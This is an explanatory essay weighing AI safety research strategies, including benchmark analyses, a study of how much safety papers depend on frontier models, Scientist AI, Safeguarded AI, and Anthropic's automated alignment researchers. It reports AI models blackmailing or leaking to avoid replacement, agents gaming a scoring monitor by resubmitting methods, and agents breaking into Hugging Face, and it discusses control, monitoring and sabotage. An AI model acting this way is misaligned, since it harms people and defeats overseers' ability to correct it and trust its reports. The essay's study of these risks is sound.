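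Researchers have since repeated this kind of analysis with newer models, and their results support the general warning more strongly than the individual numbers. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other tests of bias. Yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model. Ren and colleagues had complained in 2024 that developers were using part of BBQ as evidence of safety.

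*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Among 20 models, the correlation between general knowledge and R-Judge scores was 0.71 when the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when it counted just the safe records that a model recognised as safe. The latter correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge scores and results on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks also disappeared with more models, as the correlation went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18.

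These reversals are a reason to be cautious about the 2024 results too, since 26 models is not many more than 20. A correlation of 0.8 or −0.8 probably reflects a real relationship, but one such as 0.33 could change considerably with a different set of models.

Newer tests of agents also suggest that some safety problems get worse as capability rises. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. In one comparison of 21 models by Wang and colleagues, those with more general knowledge tended to choose blackmail or leaking more often in fictional scenarios. If that pattern continues, capability research will not solve these problems as a side effect, and an additional safety researcher will do more good working on them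 than on a problem that larger models solve anyway.

### Safety methods that companies want to use

Funders may still have reason to support safety methods that improve products, because companies are more likely to adopt methods their customers like, and a method only reduces risk if companies adopt it. Suppose ten companies each account for a tenth of some risk. Perhaps only one would adopt a method that halves its risk but slows its product, which would reduce total risk by 5 percent. All ten might adopt a weaker method that cuts their risk by only a tenth but improves their products, which would reduce total risk by 10 percent. The Singapore group's remark that adoption is the main obstacle in preventing child sexual abuse material suggests that this matters in practice.

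The reply is strongest when the method would not have existed otherwise. A company already has good reason to pay for research that stops its chatbot from insulting customers, so a foundation that pays for the same research may add little. A company is much less likely to pay for theoretical work on the goals of very advanced systems, because that work could benefit every developer without giving any of them an advantage.

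Wider use can also undo the gain. Suppose a household robot has accidents so often that few people buy it, and safety researchers cut the accident rate per robot by half. If sales then rise tenfold, there will be five times as many accidents. The public would notice ordinary accidents, and the company would have to respond. A failure that stays hidden until a system is very powerful would give no such warning. A method that removed only the visible failures could make people trust the system too soon.

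Christiano considered a similar worry, that RLHF hides problems people would otherwise fix more thoroughly. He replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that developers would have found cruder ways to hide the same problems. His reply addresses whether researchers can still study these problems, but not whether customers and regulators become overconfident, which depends on how honestly companies describe a method's limits.

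### The case for working on frontier models

Several company leaders say that safety research needs capability research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need to study frontier systems as a major reason the company exists. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* the same year that treating safety and capability separately was a false dichotomy, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase.

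The argument that safety research needs capable models is somewhat persuasive. Researchers can't learn how a scheming model would behave by studying one that can't plan, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to posing a real danger. *The Checklist*, a plan for Anthropic's safety work, warns that a company that falls behind technically will lose most of its chance to contribute. It lists staying near the frontier, subject to strict safety constraints, as perhaps the top priority of its first stage.

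Critics doubt that companies would follow this reasoning only as far as safety requires. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's essay, Matuschak complains that the essay hardly mentions incentives, although founders, investors and employees all stand to gain from moving faster. Training a frontier model for safety research takes billions of dollars, which a company has to raise by selling products. Other critics think safety researchers already have more problems than they can handle, and that new models add dangers faster than they add knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that capabilities were "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment. That would be a reason to slow down, but it doesn't by itself show that safety researchers can do their work with older models.

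### A test on 477 safety contributions

In 2026 one researcher tested the claim on 521 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of technical safety research. The researcher used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate how far the main result of each depended on a frontier model. It scored 477 of them from 1 to 4 and could not rate the other 44.

| Score | Meaning | Contributions | Share |
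|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result does not depend on experiments with AI models | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models were enough | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models made the work better, but weaker ones could also show the main result | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | The main result needed a frontier model | 13 | 2.7% |

Formal definitions and proofs about how an AI system can exploit a badly chosen goal scored 1. A method for protecting models against unforeseen attacks scored 2, because the team had shown it worked on Llama 2 7B, a small model that anyone could download. A study of whether AI agents would blackmail people to avoid being replaced scored 3. That study tested some of the best models of its time, but older ones also blackmailed people. Only a result like OpenAI's deliberative alignment scored 4. OpenAI trained its new reasoning model, o1, to think through written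 safety rules before answering, and no weaker model in the study could show the effect.

Of the contributions, 64.4 percent neither needed a frontier model nor gained much from a stronger one, and 32.9 percent benefited from stronger models without depending on them. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that safety research in general has to happen at the frontier, or with the claim that capability progress does nothing for safety.

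Highly cited papers were more likely to depend on strong models. Among the 96 scored papers with the most citations per year, 7.3 percent needed a frontier model, 47.9 percent benefited from stronger models and 44.8 percent did neither. Frontier companies had an author on 36 percent of the papers with known affiliations, but on 52 percent of the highly cited ones.

The differences between subjects were larger still. All 43 contributions in theory and agent foundations scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5 percent of the 104 in interpretability. In evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5 percent scored 3, which makes sense because evaluators want to know about the models now in use. Control and monitoring had the largest share that needed a frontier model, at 8.9 percent. Researchers can't learn much about preventing sabotage from a model too weak to carry it out. If companies stopped building more capable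 models, work on theory would hardly be affected, but research on control might lose some of its best experiments.

### What the scores leave out

The scores are uncertain. The researcher rated ten papers by hand and agreed with the language model on only five. Every disagreement was by one point, and the model's score was higher in four of the five, so the 32.9 percent figure may be too large. None of the ten papers received a 4, so nobody has checked the category that matters most to the companies' claim. A second check, on a sample of 100 papers, is more reassuring. The model gave a 4 to only 5 percent of them even when its instructions favoured the companies' view, and to none under the usual instructions.

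Citations are also a poor measure of importance, because researchers tend to cite work on widely used models and work by famous companies. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers on generative AI had far more citations than university papers, so the result for highly cited work may partly reflect who wrote it. The 7.3 percent figure represents only seven papers, and a few different classifications by the language model could halve or double it. Counting every contribution equally ignores importance, though one discovery at the frontier could be worth more than a hundred minor papers.

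The three annual reviews cover only public work. A company's most frontier-dependent safety research probably concerns unreleased models, and the company may never publish it. Researchers also choose questions they can study, so someone who can only download small models will write papers that need only small models, even if a question about the newest system would have been more valuable. The low share at score 4 therefore reflects how the field has worked with the access it had, which may differ from how it would work best.

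Past capability research clearly gave the safety field much of what it now studies. Llama 2 7B, for example, counted as an ordinary small model in this study but would probably have been near the frontier in 2020. The share of contributions scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88 percent in 2019–2022 to 61 percent in 2023, after capable chatbots became widely available, and has stayed about level since. The scores reflect judgments about whether each result could have been reached without a frontier model, so they can't show how much capability progress speeds up safety research as a whole, or how much another year of it would add. A proper estimate would need something like a comparison between researchers who gained access to a frontier model by chance and similar researchers who did not.

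The study supports the narrower conclusion that most kinds of safety research can continue for some time with existing models. The need for better research models is therefore a weak argument against slowing down, and a better one for giving outside researchers access to the models companies already have. Of the papers the researcher could classify by access, 64 percent used both downloadable and company-controlled models, as did 72 percent of the highly cited ones.

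### Using AI to do the safety research

Better models can also do safety research themselves. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues that people should direct the labour of frontier AI systems towards safety in particular. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* considers speeding up the specific abilities that would let AI systems do all safety research, so that those abilities arrive earlier relative to more dangerous ones. One example might be the ability to check long mathematical proofs. However, an AI system good enough to run safety experiments can probably run capability experiments as well.

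*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) accepts that AI should play a growing role in safety research but gives two reasons not to rely on it to solve the problem. There may be no quiet period between the arrival of AI systems that can do expert research and the widespread use of powerful agents. Safety will also probably need many layers of defence that people have to build and maintain, rather than one brilliant idea that an AI scientist could supply.

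AI could also help capability research more than safety research. Current systems do best on tasks where a computer can quickly check the result, such as whether a change makes a program faster or raises a test score. Much capability research is like this, and so are parts of safety research, such as searching for prompts that make a model break its rules. A proposal about what it means for an AI system to have a goal is much harder to check, so agent foundations may gain the least.

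In the simple model of a race between safety and capability research, doubling the speed of both does not change how much safety knowledge the world has when danger arrives. AI labour therefore helps only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research.

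## Improving existing systems or searching for new approaches to safety

Some safety researchers think that work on today's AI systems takes people and money from approaches that would matter more once AI becomes much more powerful. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Methods that make today's models safer may fail on much more capable systems.
2. An alternative would need years of work before it produced anything useful.
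3. Researchers and funders prefer work that gives results quickly.
4. Work on existing systems can therefore starve its alternatives, even if everyone involved wants AI to be safe.

All three premises are empirical, but researchers can properly test only the preference for quick results today. Interpretability has far more papers than agent foundations, and Open Philanthropy set a high bar for theory. Both facts fit such a preference, but they would also fit if funders had correctly judged that theory was making no progress.

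The other two premises are forecasts. Researchers can't test a safety method on a system that doesn't exist yet, although they can check whether methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next. Estimates of how long an alternative would take are mostly guesses.

The conclusion also depends on what people would otherwise do. An engineer who leaves an interpretability team might join a capability team rather than learn the mathematics of agency, in which case the interpretability work didn't take a researcher away from agent foundations. Students who haven't yet chosen a subject are more likely to be drawn away from the alternatives.

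### How researchers drift towards easier problems

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most safety researchers to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He attributes this pattern mainly to who stays in the field.

He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a fellowship or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report the information it has even when nobody can check it. Suppose a system guards a diamond and people judge its work through a camera. Taping a photograph of the diamond over the lens would score as well as protecting the diamond, so rewarding good camera footage won't teach the system to report a theft. After a few months, Alice understands why the problem is hard but sees that she has made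 no progress, so she moves to AI governance. Bob spends those months studying debates between AI systems. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

This process can reshape a field quickly. Suppose 50 newcomers choose a hard problem and 50 choose an easier one. Each year, 80 percent of the people on the hard problem leave, compared with 20 percent of those on the easier one. After two years, 2 people still work on the hard problem and 32 on the easier one. The easier problem has 94 percent of the remaining researchers, although nobody decided that it was more important.

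Wentworth thinks something similar happens at AI companies. A chief executive who wants to build very advanced AI first and also needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt the views of a safety thinker whose theory permits racing. Wentworth also describes a third newcomer, Carol, who realises that sensors can mislead and wonders whether she could do without them. She sees no way to begin, and within seconds she goes back to something easier. In his account, she comes up with her reasons for preferring the easier problem afterwards.

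He blames the recruitment of ordinary science students through university clubs. He would rather recruit people with about the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

Wentworth offers no data for these claims, and he says he isn't trying to convince people who think the field is working on the right problems. The selection effect is still plausible, because it requires only that people tend to leave work that is going badly. But it would occur whether or not the easier problems were useful, and Wentworth concedes that under his model it is "totally possible" that the easy things are the right things to focus on. The concentration of researchers on existing systems is therefore not evidence that their research has little value.

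### What readers replied

A reader commenting on the essay compared safety research with the history of capability research. Experts on language used to say that neural networks learned only surface patterns and made no progress towards real understanding. Scaling up those networks then worked far better than the experts had expected, so work that seems to avoid the hard part of a problem can still be progress on it.

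Wentworth accepted that progress needn't look direct. He proposed asking whether a piece of work would still matter after people had solved the rest of the problem and AI systems had changed in ways nobody can predict. He thought most work on training methods would fail this test, but he viewed interpretability much more favorably. He wrote that interpretability research might plausibly be on course to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as long as it seems to have. This is a large concession, because interpretability is the biggest subject in safety research, and it means that much of the dispute is about how much time is left.

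The comparison with capability research also supports Wentworth on one point, that popularity is a poor guide to value. The same reader pointed out that some of the papers that mattered most for scaling got little attention when they appeared.

Another reader thought Alice had given up too soon, because several imperfect methods might still work together in practice even if theoretical objections can show that each fails in the worst case. A further objection was that theorists lack regular contact with experiments and may spend years on mathematics that proves useless.

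The history of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute may explain part of the pattern that Wentworth attributes to selection. The institute did more than anyone to promote agent foundations, and when its leaders more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that the whole approach had failed. A reader who had received support from the institute thought it had made real progress but was badly organised and had paid too little attention to earlier research.

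Readers also doubted that physicists were the answer. One reader thought that hard problems without an established method mainly require someone willing to stay confused for a long time, and noted that Einstein needed about ten years to turn his first inkling into a theory. A funder can't easily distinguish such a person from someone who is stuck. Ten-year grants would help if good researchers leave hard problems because they run out of money and encouragement, but would waste money if they leave because the problems are intractable.

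### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is working on an ambitious alternative called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without preferring any outcome. Bengio and his colleagues suspect that language models pick up human goals such as self-preservation by imitating what people write, and that rewarding models for answers people like makes the problem worse.

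In the first of the design's three stages, a program rewrites the training text to separate claims from facts. If a website says that a vaccine causes an illness, the program records that the site made this claim on a certain date, and leaves open whether the claim is true. If a character in a novel begs someone not to switch it off, the plea becomes evidence about the story rather than something to imitate.

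Developers then train a neural network, the Predictor, on the rewritten data. For a statement *y* and a context *x*, the Predictor gives a probability *Q*(*y* | *x*). This is meant to match the Bayesian posterior *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*), the probability an ideal reasoner would reach after updating initial beliefs *P*₀ on all *n* items of data. For difficult questions, a second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements too and averages over them.

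In the last stage, ordinary software decides whether to release the answer. It queries the Predictor for the probability of specified harms with and without the answer's release, and compares the two as log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the risk is 0.1 percent without the answer and 1 percent with it, the log-odds rise from about −6.9 to −4.6, an increase of 2.3. If the largest allowed increase were 1, the software would withhold the answer.

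The most important rule is that training never rewards an answer for its effects in the world. Suppose developers published a system's forecasts of bank failures and then rewarded it for accuracy. The system could learn that confidently predicting a failure starts a panic that causes the failure. Training the Predictor only on a fixed set of past data doesn't reward it for making its own predictions come true.

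Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, the Predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. If that took 20 particular errors, each independent and with a 10 percent chance, the probability of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. Real errors are rarely independent, since one gap in the data can distort many answers. The proof therefore relies on the claim that dangerous patterns of error are rare among the networks training could produce, and that nothing in training favours them.

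The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or unintentional mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and it doesn't stop someone from building an agent around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues state what the program that separates claims from facts must do, but don't provide a finished algorithm. This is a serious gap, because mislabelling claims as facts would undermine every later step.

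LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). By July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts the contributions at C$150 million and €100 million. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and LawZero's own computing centre in Canada.

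LawZero, one of the best-funded efforts to develop an alternative to present AI systems, will begin by improving them. Its managers told Patriquin that they want to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, and that they might build a separate model later. A guardrail could reduce risks much sooner than a completely new kind of AI.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, took a different approach. In 2024 it began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to obtain mathematical guarantees about what AI systems do. An electricity company, for example, might ask an AI system to design a controller for its grid. The AI would supply the controller along with a proof that, in an agreed mathematical model of the grid, the chance of a blackout stays below some limit. A small, trusted program would check the proof,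 and the company would use the controller only if the proof passed.

This works because a proof can be much easier to check than to find, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. They still have to trust the model of the grid and the definition of a blackout. If the model leaves out ice on the power lines, the proof doesn't rule out blackouts caused by ice.

ARIA originally planned to build the mathematical tools, train specialised AI to use them, and apply both in important industries. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine British teams would work on the applications. The programme's political aim was for successful examples to persuade the world to use powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that checked its work in this way.

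ARIA has since changed much of this plan, largely because of ordinary AI progress. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that he had stopped choosing a team to train the specialised AI because he now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities "by default". Paying a team to develop them was therefore worth much less. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work, nearly a third of the programme's budget, into the mathematical tools. In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, wrote a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, which adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

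ARIA also cancelled the planned second round of applications in industries such as energy and medicine, and now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, teams that build secure products can get £2.5–3.5 million each, and the next deadline is 31 October 2026. The early application projects will finish as planned. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that one project's team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains work, which is useful groundwork but far from a guarantee about advanced AI.

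The programme is due to end in 2027. Ammann hopes others will build on its open-source tools after that, and is still considering who would maintain them.

Safeguarded AI therefore fits the diversion argument badly. It had £59 million and a clear plan, and research on existing systems didn't deprive it of resources, but it ran short of time. The change of direction probably saved money that ARIA would have spent duplicating the companies' work, but it also moved the programme closer to problems that give quick results. Dalrymple cited faster feedback in information technology as one reason for the new focus.

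### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the least well funded of these alternatives. Its researchers try to work out things that most other safety work takes for granted, such as what it means for a system to have a goal, and whether it will keep that goal as it learns or builds a successor. Wentworth studies whether very different minds would divide the world into the same concepts. If they would, people might be able to find a concept such as "human being" inside an AI system and use it to specify goals. One critic commenting on his essay thought the mathematics could well be correct, but that advanced AI was very unlikely to use such concepts consistently enough for this to work.

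The field's results are mostly definitions and theorems. In 2016, for instance, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The procedure is far too slow to use in practice, but it is valuable because it shows that a single method can meet certain standards of good reasoning together.

Agent foundations has no central programme or budget. The 2025 headcount lists 8 people in groups devoted to it. If each cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $2.4 million, probably less than ARIA will give a single cybersecurity team. Other theorists work alone or at universities, so the true figure is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to approach LawZero's.

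Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants to an institute for leading mathematicians and to Geoffrey Irving's new organisation may bring more mathematical work into safety, but it is unclear whether any of that work will address agency.

The diversion argument is too broad when it treats all alternatives alike. A new approach can raise hundreds of millions of dollars if one of the world's most cited scientists leads it and governments see an industrial benefit. The argument is most convincing for theories with no product and few well-known supporters, which raise much less.

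### The case for working on existing systems

Experiments on real models help researchers catch mistakes early. A researcher who thinks a new training method will make a model more honest can often find out within a week whether it does. A theorist may need years to discover that a definition of honesty leaves out something important, and may have based a lot of other work on it by then. Physicists have long relied on theory too, but they could eventually compare their theories with measurements, while agent-foundations researchers have no very powerful AI system to measure.

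The next dangerous systems will also probably resemble today's. The companies with the most computing power are building large language models and agents that run on them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also built on language models. A control method that would have stopped those agents is valuable even if a very different design appears in 2040.

Safety methods may still not carry over between models with similar designs. RLHF, for example, may fail if the next version of a model has the same design but gives answers too complicated for people to judge. A new method for understanding such answers might then matter more than another improvement to RLHF. Supporters of work on existing systems can reply that researchers will see RLHF begin to fail as models improve and will have time to adapt it. That depends on whether the failures are gradual and visible.

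Time may also be short. If very dangerous systems are five years away, research that needs ten years will finish too late. Even if those systems are ten years away, the research has to finish sooner than that, because companies need time to adopt the findings.

### How long a new approach can take

Suppose one group works on tests and training methods for existing models and produces 1 unit of safety a year from the start. Another group of the same size works on theory, produces nothing for six years, and then produces 3 units a year. After *t* years, where *t* is at least 6, the testing group has produced *t* units and the theory group 3(*t* − 6). The totals are equal when

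*t* = 3(*t* − 6), so *t* = 9.

If dangerous systems arrive before year 9, the testing group will have done more good. If they arrive later, the theory group will.

New approaches often fail. If the theory group has a 50 percent chance of success and otherwise produces nothing, its expected total output by year *t* is 1.5(*t* − 6) units, and it doesn't catch up until year 18. With a chance of success *p*, the break-even year is 18*p*/(3*p* − 1). If *p* is one in three or less, the theory group never catches up, because its expected output after the first six years is at most 1 unit a year.

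Theorists whose approach fails can still do other work, though. If everyone in the theory group learns in year 6 that the approach has failed and moves straight to testing, they produce 1 unit a year from then on, and the break-even year becomes 6 + 3/*p*.

| Chance that the theory works | Break-even year if a failed group produces nothing | Break-even year if a failed group moves to testing |
|---|---|---|
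| 100% | 9 | 9 |
| 75% | 10.8 | 10 |
| 50% | 18 | 12 |
| 40% | 36 | 13.5 |
| 33% | Never | 15 |

Being able to give up and switch to other work matters a great deal when success is unlikely. A funder could make switching easier by setting a date to review the work and by helping theorists keep up their experimental skills. Researchers may not know after six years whether they have failed, and retraining takes time, so the true figures would usually lie between the two columns.

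Comparing averages can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose dangerous systems arrive in year 12 and a theory with a 50 percent chance of success has no second use. The testing group will have produced 12 units by then, and the theory group either 18 or none, which averages 9. If the world needs 10 units to be safe, it should support testing. If it needs 15, testing alone is certain to fail, while theory has an even chance of succeeding despite its lower average. An equal split of the money that halved each group's output would produce 15 units if the theory works and 6 if it doesn't. The split has the same chance of reaching 15 as theory alone, and it still produces something useful if the theory fails.

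The premise that present methods may fail on stronger systems therefore matters more than the delay. Someone who thinks present methods will probably be good enough can reasonably put nearly all their effort into them, while someone who thinks these methods will fall short should pursue an alternative even if it is unlikely to work. The example measures both groups' work in the same units, which nobody knows how to do for real research.

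### Anthropic's automated researchers

If AI systems soon become good researchers, people might not need to spend years on new approaches to safety. They could improve today's systems first and then ask those systems to find new approaches. Dalrymple reasoned similarly when he stopped paying for abilities he expected general-purpose models to acquire anyway.

Anthropic has published several tests of how well AI does safety research. In *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an AI agent reduced problems such as political bias with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents did better than human researchers.

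The broadest test is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures for which benchmarks already existed:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
- giving in to prompts that people write to defeat safeguards
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
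- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, described it in a short paper and trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared what they had learned. They weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the benchmark questions.

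Chen and colleagues scored each method by the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average would be 57 percent, but the geometric mean would be (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 40 percent. A method scored zero if it brought no improvement on one of the benchmarks, or if it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

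The agents found improvements for all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The results on the unseen benchmark are good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. The researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Chen's team accepted 30 ideas and carried them out.

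Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven alignment failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the humans. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, excluding the chips for training, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

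The comparison was unfair to the humans, who had to submit their ideas without trying them, whereas the agents could test a method, see its score and improve it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would typically appear about 8 points better than it was. That is far too little to explain the difference on deception, but it could matter where the scores were closer. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard this as a direct comparison, and that researchers at the leading companies might have had better ideas.

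They also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction. For well-defined problems like these, a further suggestion from an experienced person seems to have added little. But all the runs still relied on earlier human work, since people had chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules, and the agents had read the human literature.

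The agents' choice of methods gives less reason to hope that they will invent alternatives. For each failure, they tended to settle on one kind of training already prominent in the literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own answers after removing the flattery. When Chen and colleagues made two more agents submit only ideas that a language model judged novel, the new method did much better in a separate audit of power seeking but worse in one of sycophancy. So agents can search more widely if told to, but in every run they still looked for training methods that improved scores on known failures.

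In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. That is impressive for about 2,400 examples, but Sonnet chose them to raise this score, so the result doesn't show that the early version was nearly as safe as the released one in general.

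### Problems whose answers are hard to check

Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and later replaced "reliably" with "well-characterized". The new wording describes the result better, because the agents succeeded on failures that people had already defined and could measure within half an hour. It is much harder to measure whether someone has asked the right question about agency, or whether the assumptions behind Scientist AI will hold in practice.

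In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain how automated research could fail without any sabotage by the AI. The agents might produce a convincing safety argument with an error that neither people nor other agents notice. People would then trust the next system when they shouldn't. This would be worse than finding no solution, because in that case they would at least know they had failed.

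Human researchers make undetected errors too, but AISI gives four reasons why the problem may be worse in automated research. Training and selection remove the mistakes that reviewers catch, leaving those they tend to miss. AI mistakes may not resemble human ones. An AI's argument may be too difficult for anyone to evaluate. And AI systems with the same parameters and training data may all make the same mistake. If five independent reviewers each miss an error 20 percent of the time, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. For five copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance could be close to 20 percent.

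In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts produced a method that the team reported, so the safeguards worked well enough here. They worked partly because the team knew the rules and could compare the code with the scores, whereas a new theory of agency has no comparable score.

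Progress on checkable problems could still help with the others. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated experimenters to improve the methods people use to judge AI's work, such as ways to detect a model that hides its aims. People could then use these methods to evaluate research that they can't check directly. For example, a team could plant known errors in hundreds of safety arguments and have agents develop tools for finding them. The tools might also find errors that nobody planted. But real errors may not resemble the planted ones, especially in work by systems more capable than those on which the team tested its tools.

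New approaches have checkable parts too. A computer can verify every step of a proof about Scientist AI or agency once someone has written it in a formal language, and ARIA is funding tools that would make this faster. Automated mathematicians could therefore help theorists a lot. They would help less with the definitions and assumptions, since a correct proof about the wrong definition of a goal could leave people overconfident.

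Improved systems will probably do part of the search for new approaches, but the evidence so far doesn't justify leaving the whole search to them. The systems would have to become good at judging hard-to-check ideas before becoming dangerous. Chen and colleagues themselves expect safety research to improve more slowly than capability research because feedback on it is harder to get.

Automated researchers may help new approaches indirectly, by lowering the opportunity cost of working on them. Wen and colleagues say the field has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. If an agent can do good work on a well-defined problem for a few dollars an hour, a person who leaves that problem for agent foundations gives up less than before. Some people will have to stay to choose benchmarks, watch for cheating and check results. The others will move only if someone is willing to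 pay them for several years without quick results.

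## Whether work on large language models crowds out other kinds of AI

Capability researchers disagree about whether language models have taken so much talent, computing power and publication space that other designs, which might eventually have done better, never got a fair trial. If so, the opportunity cost of language models includes what the best of those designs would have become.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, said in a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*) that OpenAI had "basically set back progress towards AGI by quite a few years", probably five to ten. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system that can quickly learn almost any new skill from very little data. He blamed OpenAI for ending the open publication of frontier research and for setting off a wave of hype in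 which language models "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He recalled that around 2015 AI had perhaps a thousandth as many researchers but progressed faster, because they explored more directions.

Secrecy and crowding out are separate complaints. Secrecy slows everyone down, including people who work on language models, and a company that published everything could still draw the whole field towards one design. Chollet didn't explain how he arrived at five to ten years, so it is unclear how much of the delay he attributes to each. He was also launching a million-dollar prize for new ideas at the time, which gave him a reason to stress how badly the field needed them.

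Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025, after more than a decade as its chief AI scientist, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He acknowledged to *Wired* that language models were becoming very good at writing code, but said "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (quoted in The News, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). In July 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he still considered language models a dead end.

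LeCun argues that a program trained to predict words has no grounding in the physical world and no lasting memory of what happens to it. AMI is developing world models, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict how a situation will change if a machine takes a given action. Money.bg's *Един от създателите на технологията зад ChatGPT е убеден*, which relays a Quartz article, reports that if someone in a video generated by present systems puts down a coffee cup and reaches for it a minute later, the cup may have changed colour or disappeared.

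Chollet favours a different replacement, systems that learn a stock of small programs and search for new combinations of them to solve each unfamiliar problem.

### How a design becomes hard to replace

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, is an example. Researchers had many of its main ideas by the 1980s but couldn't use them at scale until the 2010s, when they had enough data and could run the calculations on graphics chips developed for video games.

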